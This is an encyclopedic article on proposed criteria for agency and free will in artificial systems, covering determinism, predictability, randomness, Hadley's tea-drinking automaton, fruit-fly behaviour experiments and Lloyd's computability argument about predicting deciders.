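# Criteria for agency and free will in artificial systems

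## What the criteria are and what they are meant to settle

Philosophers, physicists, biologists and computer scientists have proposed criteria for agency and free will in artificial systems. The criteria are meant to settle whether a machine acts on its own account or merely passes on what its makers, users and circumstances put into it. Most of them concern how well anyone can predict the machine, how much it depends on things outside itself, and what its memory and inner workings add to its behaviour. Most of the subject's vocabulary and difficulties come from the much older debate about free will in humans.

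Suppose a delivery robot carrying a parcel from a depot to a house comes to a fork and takes the path through the park instead of the road. What would have to be true of the robot for that choice to be its own? Perhaps it must also have been able to take the road, or the choice must have started in the robot and not in the depot's software office, or perhaps it is enough that the robot compared the two routes and acted on the result. A machine could meet any one of these conditions and fail the others. To apply them to real machines, researchers also need operational criteria, which are conditions that an investigator can check by a stated procedure, such as observing the system, measuring something in it or intervening on it.

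### Agency and free will

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. On the standard theory, a movement counts as an action if the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases like Donald Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. His desire caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a less demanding notion, minimal agency, which requires a unified entity, distinct from its environment, to do something by itself in accord with a goal and to keep itself alive in doing so. On this account, bacteria are agents, but no existing artificial system is.

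Theories therefore disagree about whether the delivery robot is an agent. A neutral definition is that an agent is a system that acts toward goals based on information about its surroundings, but theories differ on what else it needs.

A system might be an agent without having free will. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes free will to be an entity's capacity to choose and control its own actions, and divides it into intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes two common ways of explaining what it means for an action to be "up to" someone. One is that the agent had alternative possibilities, meaning that two or more actions were open at the moment of choice. The other is sourcehood, meaning that the action originated in the agent and not merely in causes that passed through the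 agent. Many philosophers require both.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an act without having had any alternative. In a later version of his thought experiment, a neurosurgeon has hidden a device in Jones's brain that will make him vote for Clinton if he shows any inclination to vote for Bush. Jones decides on Clinton by himself, so the device never intervenes. He could not have voted for Bush, but the vote still seems to be his own. Critics reply that the device must rely on some earlier sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, the story assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist will already deny that Jones is responsible. If it does not, Jones could have decided otherwise. A test of a machine should examine how the machine actually came to act if responsibility depends on being the source of the act, but what else could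 have happened if responsibility requires alternatives.

Neither condition mentions consciousness, and List treats the question of free will in AI separately from the question of sentience. Free will is more closely related to moral responsibility, because philosophers often define it as the control that responsibility requires. But responsibility commonly also requires other things, such as some awareness of what one is doing, so a machine with free will would not automatically deserve blame.

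### Compatibilism and its rivals

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow the world only one possible future. Compatibilists think that free will can exist in such a world, and incompatibilists deny it. The best-known argument for incompatibilism is the Consequence Argument, which Peter van Inwagen summarised roughly as follows: if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past; neither of those is up to us; therefore our acts are not up to us either. Many compatibilists answer that freedom depends on how an act comes about, for example through deliberation that would have led to a different act had there been good reason for one. Libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics) are incompatibilists who believe that people have free will, and hence that some human acts are undetermined. Free-will sceptics believe that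 nobody has it. Galen Strawson, one of them, thinks free will is impossible in any world. He argues that to be ultimately responsible for a choice, a person would have to have chosen the character behind it, and the character behind that choice, and so on without end.

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 59% of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 19% libertarianism and 11% the view that there is no free will (PhilPapers, *Free will*). Among departments comparable with those in the 2009 survey, the compatibilist share rose from 59.1% to 62.8%. A majority doesn't settle the question, but anyone who proposes that a machine must be undetermined to have free will needs to argue for that premise, because most respondents reject or lean against it.

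### A machine with an internal state

Most of the proposed criteria fit into one simple model. Let $s$ be the robot's internal state, meaning whatever inside it affects its next action in addition to the current input: the battery charge, the stored map, a record that a fence blocked the park yesterday. Let $x$ be the current input, such as a camera picture or an order from the depot. At each step the robot produces an action $a$ and moves to a new state $s'$:

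$$a = g(s, x), \qquad s' = f(s, x)$$

As written, this system is deterministic, meaning that the same state and input always yield the same action and next state. Hadley says in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon* that anyone who has complete knowledge of the initial conditions and knows the rules can predict the outcome.

A system is stochastic if its rules also include a random term $r$ that takes a fresh value at every step, so that $a = g(s, x, r)$ and $s' = f(s, x, r)$. State and input then fix only the probabilities of what happens next. At the fork, the robot might take the park route with probability 0.7 and the road with probability 0.3.

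A pseudo-random system looks like a stochastic one and is in fact deterministic. Suppose the robot stores a number $z$ from 0 to 15. At each fork it takes the park if $z$ is 8 or more and the road otherwise, and then replaces $z$ with the remainder of $5z + 1$ after division by 16. Starting from $z = 0$, it takes the road three times, the park three times, the road once, the park four times, the road three times, the park once and the road once, after which the series repeats. A neighbour who watches ten trips will probably see no pattern. Someone who knows the rule and the starting number can name every turn in advance. There is no $r$ in this machine at all, because $z$ is simply part of $s$. (Practical generators use far larger numbers, so the repetition takes far longer to show.)

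These definitions apply to a machine as someone has modelled it, which is different from determinism about the world. A deterministic robot could receive chance inputs from an undetermined world. Conversely, $r$ might stand for electrical noise that physics fully determines but that the engineer has left out of $s$.

If $s$ drops out and $a = g(x)$, the machine is purely reactive, so the same picture of the fork always leads to the same turn. A machine with memory can respond differently to the same picture because of something that happened to it earlier. But different responses to one input do not prove that a machine has memory, since noise would also produce them. An engineer, unlike a bystander, can tell the two apart by restoring the same stored state and replaying the same input. A deterministic machine will repeat itself, and so will a pseudo-random one if the engineer also restores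 $z$. A stochastic machine will vary over enough replays.

The phrase "it could have taken the road" is also ambiguous. On the categorical reading, it means that the road was possible with everything up to that moment held fixed. In the model, this requires one pair $(s, x)$ to allow two different actions, which is impossible for a deterministic machine. On the conditional reading, it means that the robot would have taken the road if it had chosen to or, in cruder mechanical terms, if its state had ranked the road higher. Nearly any machine whose state affects its actions passes this test, and the test seems too easy for people as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Luke, whose agoraphobia makes him unable even to choose to go outside. It may be true that he would go outside if he chose to, but he plainly isn't free to do so. Compatibilists have since proposed more elaborate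 conditionals, but critics argue that these still wrongly count people with phobias like Luke's as free to do otherwise.

### Unpredictability, self-sufficiency and internal state

Whether a system is predictable depends on the predictor's knowledge and computing time. Unpredictability appeals to people as a criterion because it looks like evidence of open alternatives, but a predictor can fail with the delivery robot because it lacks the rules $f$ and $g$, the present state, the future inputs, or the time to finish the calculation before the robot moves. None of these failures requires any randomness in the robot. Randomness also doesn't guarantee much unpredictability. If noise sends the robot the wrong way once in a thousand trips, a forecaster who ignores the noise will be right 999 times. Hadley accordingly treats predictability, randomness and indeterminism as three different concepts,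 and List rejects unpredictability as a test of free will.

Self-sufficiency, or independence from the outside, is closer to sourcehood. Authors use the idea in three senses, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

- *Behaviour not fixed by inputs.* The same $x$ can go with different actions, because $s$ or $r$ makes a difference.
- *Self-maintenance.* The system produces and repairs the parts it runs on. The biologist Keith Farnsworth demands a strict form of this, organisational closure, in which the parts produce and maintain one another and so the whole.
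- *Goals of one's own.* The system pursues ends that belong to it and not to its owner. For Barandiaran and colleagues, even a very simple organism has such an end, namely to go on existing.

A robot with a noisy steering motor is self-sufficient in one sense, because its inputs do not determine its behaviour, even though it depends on a technician to replace its battery and a company to decide where it goes.

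Even if a deterministic machine's action doesn't depend on its current input, it still depends on the machine's starting state and earlier inputs. The state after two steps is $f(f(s_0, x_0), x_1)$, and in general the state at any time is a function of the starting state $s_0$, which the manufacturer set, and all the inputs the world has supplied since. This is the Consequence Argument applied to a single machine. Alfred Mele raises a related problem with a story about a goddess, Diana, who creates a zygote in a deterministic world, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will commit a particular murder thirty years later. Ernie deliberates, responds to reasons and acts on motives he endorses, yet many people judge that he is not responsible. Some compatibilists hold that he is responsible, because Diana only created him and never interfered with his life afterwards. The case is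 more realistic for robots than for people, since robots ordinarily have designers. If Diana's foresight and planning mean that Ernie is not responsible, then a deterministic robot whose maker built it to do exactly what it did should not be responsible either.

Internal state, which includes memory, is the easiest of the criteria to satisfy. A lamp with a push-button has internal state, since the same press turns it on or off depending on whether it was already on, but nobody thinks the lamp makes choices. Any weight given to internal state must therefore depend on whether the state represents the surroundings, carries a goal, or changes with the results of earlier actions.

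### Determined or random

All of these criteria face an old dilemma. If the robot is deterministic, its state and input allow it only to go through the park, and both result from things it did not control, so the choice seems not to be up to the robot. Suppose instead that the choice depends partly on a random term, and that the robot really could have taken the road. If we put the robot back in exactly the same state at the same fork a thousand times, it goes through the park about 700 times and takes the road about 300 times, and nothing in the robot before the choice distinguishes the two groups of runs. The choice seems no more up to the robot than before. Derk Pereboom makes the same objection to theories on which a person's reasons only make a decision about 50% probable. In that case, he says, "nothing settles whether the decision will occur".

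Compatibilists reject the first half of the dilemma. Some early compatibilists, including Hume, went further and thought that free will needs determinism, because an act is the agent's own only if it depends on the agent's motives. Libertarians reject the second half, commonly replying that an agent exercises control in the act of choosing rather than in the moments before. Some add that the agent itself is a cause, in addition to its reasons and other states. The state-machine model has no term for such a cause, and an investigator who records only states, inputs and noise could not detect one.

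Short of that, we should look at the structure of $f$ and $g$. One robot might take the route through the park seven times in ten because of a loose wheel. Another might do so because it weighs distance against crowding and uses a random number to pick when the scores are close. An observer who counted only the turns would find the same odds for both. If the second robot is the better candidate for having chosen its route, the reason is how it uses its state and input, not the random term itself.

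## A clockwork automaton and a fruit fly: unpredictability seen from outside

Hadley, a physicist at the University of Warwick, asks how much an outside observer could learn about whether a machine is deterministic. His example is a fairground automaton. When a visitor inserts a coin, the figure pours a cup of tea, perhaps adds milk and sugar, and then either lifts the cup to its lips or leaves it on the table. Hadley imagines increasingly complicated mechanisms behind this last step, but the visitor can still see only what the figure does.

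### From one cog to ten

In its simplest form, the automaton drinks every time it gets a coin, and anyone who has watched it for a few minutes can predict what it will do. Hadley then has it drink only on every other coin. The input is the same, but a cog now switches between two positions, so the outcome also depends on the automaton's internal state. A visitor who sees one performance cannot predict the next, but can work out the rule after seeing a few more.

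A second cog makes the rule much harder to spot. The automaton now drinks on every second coin and on every seventh, but not on multiples of fourteen. Put differently, one cog comes round every two coins and another every seven, and the figure drinks when exactly one of them has come round:

| Coin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
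| Two-coin cog | | × | | × | | × | | × | | × | | × | | × |
| Seven-coin cog | | | | | | | × | | | | | | | × |
| Drinks? | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |

After the fourteenth coin the series starts again. To predict the next decision, an observer needs to know the design of the box and the current position of the cogs. Someone who knows the design but arrives halfway through can work out the position by watching the figure's decisions. Five decisions may be too few, because the run no, yes, no, yes, no occurs at coins 1 to 5, after which the figure drinks, and also at coins 9 to 13, after which it doesn't. Six decisions are always enough (Hadley allows seven).

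A list of the parts does not fully specify the design. Suppose the seven-coin cog flipped the lever and left it flipped, instead of reversing it for only one turn. The automaton would still drink on coins 2, 4, 6 and 7, but then on 9, 11, 13 and 14. An observer who had seen only seven coins could not tell which of the two designs it had.

Ten cogs with ten possible gear ratios each give $10^{10}$ arrangements, and an observer who checked one per second would need more than 300 years to check them all. The main obstacle is computing time, not a shortage of data. Each yes-or-no decision can at best halve the list of candidates, so as few as 34 decisions might identify the arrangement if the observer knew that the box held ten such cogs and could work through the list fast enough. A very slow cog creates a different difficulty. Hadley imagines one that moves the lever once in 999,983 coins.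 At a coin a minute, it would act about once in two years, and the change would look spontaneous to anyone who saw it.

### A random table, a clock and a quantum source

Hadley next adds randomness to the box. One way is to cut a wheel to match a table of random numbers, for example with a tooth for every odd number and a gap for every even one. The wheel works like the disc in a musical box. It fixes every decision in advance, yet the decisions have all the statistical properties of random numbers.

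Another way is to install a clock that counts nanoseconds and have the figure drink if the count is odd when the coin drops. This machine is also deterministic, but its input now includes the exact moment the coin drops, which no visitor can control finely enough to choose the result. Finally, a quantum event with two equally likely outcomes, such as a measurement of a particle's spin, could set the lever. On the usual understanding of quantum theory, this automaton is truly stochastic.

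An engineer could tell some of these machines apart by replaying the same state and input, which here means building exact replicas and dropping in the coins at the same nanosecond. Two copies of the wheel version would give the same result, as would two copies of the clock version, but two copies of the quantum version would give different results about half the time. A visitor who sees only a sealed box and a series of drinks and refusals cannot make this comparison.

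### Can a record of decisions reveal indeterminism?

Hadley concludes that no conceivable test could distinguish the decisions of a deterministic agent from those of an indeterministic one. His best argument is that someone could record the results of a quantum source and cut them into a gear wheel. The wheel would then produce exactly the same decisions as the quantum source did, so no one could tell from the record which mechanism was in the box.

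The recipe also works when the observer interacts with the machine. An engineer can build a deterministic version of any stochastic agent with the rule $a = g(s, x, r)$ by drawing a long list of random numbers beforehand and storing it in the machine. The machine then reads the next number wherever the original would have generated one. To an observer who hasn't seen the list, every possible series of answers is exactly as probable as it would be from the original, whatever questions the observer asks.

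The claim needs some qualification, because a finite list runs out. A deterministic machine with a limited number of internal states and an unchanging input must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. An observer who knew how much the machine could store could therefore tell that it was deterministic by watching for long enough. Hadley allows for this by requiring the mechanism to be complex compared with the number of decisions under study. He also mentions physics experiments that distinguish quantum randomness from classical substitutes. They use pairs of entangled particles, far apart, in high vacuum and at very low temperatures, and he considers it inconceivable that such conditions exist in our heads.

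A more serious limitation is that records of decisions aren't the only evidence. An investigator who opened the box and found a radioactive source connected to the lever would have good reason to call the automaton stochastic. Hadley raises the possibility of dissecting a suspected automaton but does not pursue it. The sealed box example therefore doesn't establish his further conclusion that no conceivable test could show human decision-making to be indeterministic. And if no record of decisions can show that an agent is indeterministic, none can show that it is deterministic either, so the lack of behavioural evidence for indeterminism is no evidence against it.

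The automaton does show that unpredictability is far too easy to produce to serve as a test of free will, since two cogs can produce some. Hadley thinks that real indeterminism is no better a test. He is thinking of two-stage models of free will, in which a partly random process generates possible actions and a rational process then selects one. A radioactive source connected to a simple processor that moves a robot arm would have both stages, he says, but it is only a variation on the Geiger counter, and nobody has suggested that a Geiger counter has free will. Supporters of two-stage models could fairly answer that a Geiger counter has no reasons and doesn't weigh options, so it has no real second stage. But in giving this answer, they concede that a random source alone isn't enough for free will.

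### An agent that answers challenges

Hadley looks for something other than unpredictability that leads people to attribute free will. He imagines that a rocket lands and a figure in a spacesuit steps out, which may be an alien as free as we are or a robot that aliens have programmed. Asking it whether it has free will is useless, because a programmer could easily have made it answer yes. Hadley proposes challenging it to take what he calls an exceptional action, which is rare, has no apparent value to the agent and may even be harmful, such as going close to a fire. If it changes its behaviour in response, we will conclude that it could do otherwise, but if it always follows its own logic whatever the challenge, we will regard it as an automaton. The test is statistical, since one trial proves little, but the action is so unlikely in ordinary circumstances that a few repetitions should be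 enough.

Hadley then describes a deterministic agent that would pass. He starts with a standard computer science design, in which an agent has several goals with different weights, predicts the effects of its possible actions and picks the action with the highest total score. It might weigh hunger, politeness and the prospect of dinner when deciding whether to take a second biscuit. Adding a random number to the decision could make the agent less predictable, but he argues that this would give it no more freedom than the tea-drinker has. Instead he adds a goal he calls independence, which the agent satisfies by responding to a challenge to do otherwise.

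Suppose an agent scores signing with its right hand at 0.9 and signing with its left hand at 0.3, so it always signs with its right. Then someone asks, "Do you have to use your right hand?" The independence goal now adds 0.8 to any action that departs from the agent's habit, which raises the left hand's score to 1.1, and the agent signs with its left. Only the input has changed, while the weights and rules are the same.

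Hadley also lets the agent generate challenges for itself and record the results. Over time it gathers evidence that it can interrupt any of its habits. If it can handle abstract ideas and doesn't know exactly how it makes decisions, he expects it to arrive at the concept of free will and apply it to itself. (The physicist Seth Lloyd bases a test on an agent's inability to predict itself.) Hadley says such a computer would have free will, and he thinks reward and punishment could make sense for it, since it could learn from experience by adjusting the weights of its goals.

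The model explains quite well why people think they could have used the other hand. Hadley takes this to mean that they would have acted differently in another mood, or if someone had prompted them. His agent satisfies this conditional reading of "could have done otherwise". Like any deterministic machine, it fails the categorical reading, which requires that the outcome could have been different with every atom in the room in the same place, though people rarely mean this. Hadley answers that the categorical question has no place in the debate about free will, but incompatibilists dispute this, and the model provides no independent support for his answer.

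"Independence" is also an odd name for the added goal, because an agent that reliably does the opposite of what it usually does whenever someone dares it to is easy to manipulate. A prankster could keep sending it towards the fire. The test would also count against a stubborn person who understood the dare and walked away. Hadley could reply that independence is one goal among many and that a sensible agent will sometimes rank safety above it. But then a refusal shows nothing by itself, and the observer needs to know why the agent refused.

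Hadley accepts that his test can produce false positives. People who pray for a storm to end, and see it end, are in effect applying the test to the weather, and he uses this to explain why some cultures have attributed free choice to volcanoes and storms. He also predicts that an audience will attribute free will to a cartoon character if it responds to challenges. He proposes an experiment using cartoons, because an animator can vary a character's behaviour without changing its appearance, but he does not report having carried it out. A positive result would show how people judge free will, which might not match who has it.

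### Choosing again at random

*A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (Sanchis, 2018) gives randomness a much larger role. By its definition, an agent has free will if it can follow a predictable choice immediately with a random one. In the model, a predictable component first picks one of $N$ options. A switch then either keeps that choice or reopens it. If it reopens the choice, an unpredictable component draws a new one from the $N$ options plus an "empty" option, which means doing nothing and so acts as a veto.

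In his example, an agent has to travel to a point at most ten kilometres away. It goes by car if it is raining, by bicycle if the sky is grey and on foot if the weather is nice. One sunny day the predictable component selects walking, but influences that the agent may not know about, perhaps something like an intuition or a change of mood, trigger the switch. The agent then picks at random among walking, cycling, driving and staying where it is. If all four are equally likely, it will still walk a quarter of the time.

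Sanchis defends the arrangement by considering what would happen if each part were missing. An agent with only the predictable component would resemble an accounting program, and one with only the random component would behave erratically. Without the switch, the same component would always determine the final choice. He also objects that two-stage models are too broad. A chess program meets their requirements by generating possible moves and choosing the best one, but he doesn't want to say that it has free will. His own definition excludes the program because it never goes back on its choice.

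But a programmer could make the chess program meet the definition in a few minutes, by having it discard one in every fifty of its chosen moves and play a random legal move or none at all. The altered program would play worse, and it is hard to see how it would be freer. Sanchis accepts that his process is easy to implement and that any entity that carries it out has free will. Yet he believes that humans are the only living beings that have it, which is hard to reconcile with how little the definition requires.

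Alžběta Krausová, a lawyer, and Hananel Hazan, a computer scientist, went further in 2013. They argued that an artificial intelligence meant to match the human mind needs a mechanism of free will, and that unpredictability is one of its main characteristics. In their view, a machine that only builds new rules on top of old ones will never reach an original understanding of anything. They wanted to give the machine a random number generator so that it could decide against all logic at any time. The generator had to be quantum because software produces numbers that only look random. Sanchis, by contrast, says that the quality of the random choice is secondary. The tea-drinking automaton supports his view, because if a machine keeps its generator in a sealed box, swapping a quantum source for a good pseudo-random one makes no practical difference to what it does.

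All such proposals face the old objection that chance adds no control. On the sunny day, Sanchis's agent has a reason to walk. If it drives instead, it has no reason to do so. It also did not decide to leave the choice to chance, because influences it may know nothing about triggered the switch to chance. List holds that a choice can be free even if others can predict it.

A veto doesn't help much, though some people hope that we can freely stop ourselves from acting on impulses that arise unconsciously. *There Is No Free Won't*, an experimental study of brain activity before decisions to hold back, concludes that such decisions may come at least partly from random background fluctuations in the excitability of the cortex. If so, a random veto might be a realistic model of some human restraint, but not of control.

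Randomness can still be useful to an agent. It breaks ties between equally good options, can make the agent try things it would otherwise never try, and makes it harder to exploit. These advantages depend on the agent using chance at the right times and to the right degree, and some biologists believe that animals evolved to do so.

### Fruit flies in a featureless arena

Animals behave variably even when nothing around them changes. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) tried to find out why. According to what they call the robot hypothesis, a brain turns sensory input into movement by fixed rules, and the variation is noise. The alternative is that the brain generates the variation itself.

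The researchers glued each fruit fly by its head and thorax to a small copper hook and clamped the hook to a torque meter at the centre of a cylinder 58 mm across. The fly could beat its wings but could not turn. Twenty times a second, the meter recorded how strongly the fly was trying to turn left or right. Thirteen flies flew for thirty minutes inside a plain white cylinder that never moved, so each fly saw the same thing whatever it did. Two control groups of thirteen flies could rotate the cylinder by trying to turn. One group saw a single black stripe and the other saw an even pattern.

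Although the white arena never changed, the torque fluctuated over its entire range. It drifted and also showed short bursts, or spikes, which correspond to the abrupt turns flies make in free flight. The researchers measured the intervals between spikes and compared them with the output of increasingly complex random generators.

The simplest generator was a Poisson process, in which a spike is equally likely at every moment. The researchers fitted one to each fly from the white arena. All three groups of flies deviated from ideal randomness more than these artificial series did (p < 0.03 for each group) and produced too many long intervals for a Poisson process. A Cox process, in which the rate of spikes itself varies at random, reproduced the long intervals. To see whether the order of the intervals also mattered, the researchers shuffled each series 1,000 times and compared its correlation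 dimension, a measure of structure, before and after. Shuffled Cox series often resembled the originals on this measure, but shuffled fly series rarely did (p < 0.02 for the difference between each fly group and the Cox process). The timing of a fly's turn therefore depends partly on its earlier turns, which requires some form of memory.

Some random processes also have this kind of memory, so the researchers tried a cascade of ten Poisson processes in which each one drives the rate of the next. They measured how fast the fluctuations in a series grow with its length. Without long-range correlations, they grow as $t^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The exponent differed from this value in all three groups of flies (p < 0.001). It also differed in the cascade when the links between levels were nonlinear (their output was not proportional to their input). But the cascade's exponent still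 fell short of that of the flies in the white arena, to which the researchers had fitted the cascade (p < 0.005).

In the last test, the researchers used half of each series to predict the other half. A linear forecast gives all past stretches of the series equal weight, while a nonlinear one gives more weight to stretches that closely resemble the current one. If the nonlinear forecast is more accurate, the process behind the series is probably nonlinear. For the intervals between spikes, the nonlinear forecasts were slightly but consistently better, although neither kind was very accurate. Forecasts of the complete torque record were much more accurate, and the nonlinear ones were again better.

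A nonlinear deterministic process can be very hard to predict. Take the rule

$$y' = 3.9\,y\,(1-y),$$

an example of the logistic map, which Maye and colleagues used for one of their comparison series. Starting from $y = 0.2$ and from $y = 0.201$, the results stay close together for the first few steps. By the eleventh step they are about 0.34 and 0.72. A forecaster who knows the rule perfectly but measures the starting value with an error of one part in two hundred will soon be wrong. The automaton with two cogs isn't like this. An observer who has found its rule and its position can predict it for as long as the mechanism lasts.

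Brains contain many nonlinear components, so the researchers simulated a simple agent to check whether such components alone could explain the result. The agent had three linked nonlinear units, one of which activated two others that produced left and right turns. When they adjusted it so that its output looked like a fly's, the forecasts showed no sign of nonlinearity. The sign appeared only when they made the agent unstable, and then its output no longer looked like a fly's. They inferred that the fly's turning circuits operate in an unstable state in which small differences grow, and suggested that evolution has favoured this arrangement.

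The experiment is good evidence that the fly's turns are not mere noise. It is weaker evidence for a special mechanism for spontaneity, since one simulated agent's failure to match a fly is little reason to think that the many others researchers might build would fail too. The experiment also does not show that the fly is undetermined. Maye and colleagues call its behaviour "indeterminate", but they stress that the processes behind it may be deterministic.

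### Brembs's account and Hadley's reply

One member of the team, the neurobiologist Björn Brembs, later used these results to argue that free will is a biological trait. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) starts from the disadvantages of being predictable. Many fish escape by bending away from a sudden disturbance in the water. The tentacled snake exploits this reflex by disturbing the water with the rear part of its body, and the fish darts into its mouth. Cockroaches flee from moving air, but at angles too variable for a predator to anticipate.

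Brembs also argues that brains control how variable they are. Experimenters can train a tethered fly to stop turning left by heating it whenever it does, and its behaviour then becomes less variable. Animals' behaviour usually becomes more variable again in a new situation. This is an important difference from a Geiger counter, whose clicks do not become more or less random depending on what would be useful.

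On Brembs's account, free will has two stages. The brain first generates options, partly by amplifying small random disturbances, and then selects among them according to the animal's reasons, desires and motives. He treats free will as a matter of degree, so biologists should ask how much of it a given animal has. Brembs agrees that unpredictability alone is not enough. He says nobody would hold a person responsible for harm caused by convulsions during an epileptic seizure.

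Hadley cites this article as an example of the reasoning he rejects. Genetically identical animals do behave differently in closely controlled surroundings, but so does a clockwork automaton, and any sufficiently complex deterministic system is unpredictable in practice. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors*, for example, describes robots that explore by a purely deterministic mechanism, yet their behaviour varies in ways that an observer cannot trace to a source.

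The disagreement is partly about words. Brembs says it is unknown whether the disturbances that the brain amplifies are quantum events or ordinary thermal noise, and that for his purposes it doesn't matter. But he also claims that animals can choose differently given identical circumstances *and history*, and here Hadley's reply is decisive. The white arena held the fly's surroundings constant but not the fly, and the experiment showed that the fly's past turns influence its next one. The same goes for an experiment Brembs describes in which an isolated leech nervous system responds to the same electrical stimulus sometimes with swimming movements and sometimes with crawling. Nobody restored the nervous system to an earlier state before applying the stimulus again. These results show that the same input can produce different behaviour, which is also true of the automaton that drinks on alternate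 coins.

Hadley's reply does not undermine other parts of the account. The tea-drinker has no use for its unpredictability and cannot adjust it, whereas a fly that varies its turns may escape a predator and can learn to vary them less. If these differences make the fly a better candidate for agency, the evidence comes from training experiments and the fly's way of life, and the statistics of its turns are only a starting point.

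### Flies in free flight

Later work supports the finding that the turns are not simply random, but suggests that spontaneous turns may be less common than the experiment with tethered flies indicated. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* applies measures of algorithmic complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that reproduces a series, to the original recordings. It also finds little randomness in the behaviour of flies without stimuli. This checks the original analysis but does not replicate the experiment with new flies.

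In *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013) released flies in a cylinder two metres wide with a red and green checkerboard on its wall. Eleven cameras tracked 88 flies for about 1.4 hours in total, and the researchers detected 6,613 abrupt turns. They then looked for a single number that would account for how often a fly turned left or right. The number would be computed from the fly's position and heading, which determine what it would be seeing.

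The researchers could predict the rates of left and right turns from one number in about 93% of the situations they distinguished. The prediction failed mainly when a fly was close to the wall and heading straight at it. Flies made about four turns a second where the visual stimulus was strongest, compared with a background rate of about 0.4 that didn't depend on the stimulus. The researchers concluded that comparatively few turns in free flight are spontaneous, contrary to earlier suggestions. This is consistent with the result from the white arena, where flies had nothing to react to, but it makes that result a poor guide to how flies behave when they have something to see.

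Predicting a rate is also much easier than predicting an individual turn. In the middle of the arena, left and right turns were equally likely. The model predicted this ratio correctly but could not predict which way a particular fly would turn next. The researchers also could not determine whether the background turns came from chance or from states inside the fly that they could not observe. Censi and colleagues compare the problem to watching a pseudo-random number generator from outside.

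## Lloyd's self-test and the problem of predicting a decider

People who watched the tea-drinking automaton or the flies had to guess what was going on inside them. In *A Turing Test for Free Will* (2012), Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that even someone with a complete description of a deterministic decision-maker cannot always tell in advance what it will decide. He thinks this is why people have the impression that their will is free, and he proposes a test that decision-makers apply to themselves.

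Like Hadley, Lloyd seeks an account of freedom that does not rely on chance. He assumes that deciding is a physical process and that a computer could in principle simulate any such process, whether in a person, a machine or a dog that must fight or flee. He can therefore treat every decision-maker, or "decider", as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A decider receives a description of a yes-or-no question and answers yes, answers no, or computes forever.

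### The halting problem

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is known as the halting problem, and Lloyd extends the proof from stopping to deciding. Suppose somebody has written a perfect predictor. Given the description of any decider and any question, it always finishes and correctly reports "yes", "no" or "never decides". The argument against it has four steps:

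1. The description of a decider is a string of symbols, so it can also serve as a question for a decider.
2. A programmer builds the predictor into a new decider, which we can call Contrary. When Contrary receives the description of some decider, it runs the predictor to find out how that decider would respond to its own description.
3. Contrary then does something different. If the prediction is yes, it answers no. If the prediction is no or "never decides", it answers yes.
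4. The programmer now gives Contrary its own description. Whatever the predictor reports about Contrary, Contrary does something else, so the predictor is wrong.

A perfect predictor therefore cannot exist. Lloyd notes that the argument holds equally for deterministic, probabilistic and quantum machines. Some decisions can still be predicted, but every prediction method fails on others, and no general method can identify the predictable ones beforehand. If we allow the predictor to make mistakes, better methods can lower the failure rate, but none can bring it to zero.

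Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, present the same argument as a story about an agent who hears a prediction about herself and deliberately does the opposite. They conclude that if people have libertarian free will, it must come from something outside physics that no computer can simulate. But Contrary is a computer program, and a very short one apart from the predictor. A toy car could defy predictions if its maker wired it to turn right whenever someone showed it a card marked "left", much as Hadley's agent changes hands when challenged. This works only if someone shows the car the card, so a forecaster who kept the prediction secret could still be right.

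### Deciding within a time limit

Real deciders have deadlines. For example, a dog that has not decided to flee by the time an attacker arrives has to fight. Lloyd therefore gives each decider a time limit $T$, measured in computational steps, and counts a failure to answer by then as a no. The limit can be longer for longer descriptions and questions. Prediction is now always possible, because anyone can run the decider until the deadline and see what it does. The remaining question is whether a predictor could reliably be at least as quick as the decider.

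Lloyd answers this with a method that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Number all the deciders, and number all the questions in the same way, so that any number $k$ can stand for either. Let $f(d, k)$ be the answer that decider $d$ gives to question $k$ within the time limit, with 1 for yes and 0 for no or silence. The corner of the resulting table might look like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
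|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Decider 1 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Decider 2 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Decider 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0** |

Now take the answers on the diagonal and reverse them:

$$g(k) = \text{NOT } f(k, k)$$

Here $g$ begins 0, 1, 0, 1. It differs from decider 0 on question 0, from decider 1 on question 1, and so on down the table, so it does not match any row. The table has a row for every decider, showing what it can answer within the limit, so no decider can compute $g$ in time $T$.

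Suppose, however, that a general predictor could compute $f(d, k)$ in time $T$ for every $d$ and $k$. A programmer could then compute $g$ in practically the same time, by running the predictor on $(k, k)$ and reversing the result. This program would be one of the deciders in the table, say number $n$, so its answer to question $n$ would be $g(n) = f(n, n)$. But by definition $g(n) = \text{NOT } f(n, n)$. This is a contradiction, so every general predictor must sometimes take longer than $T$. It need not take vastly longer, because Hartmanis and Stearns showed that a machine can compute $g$ in time of order $T^2$.

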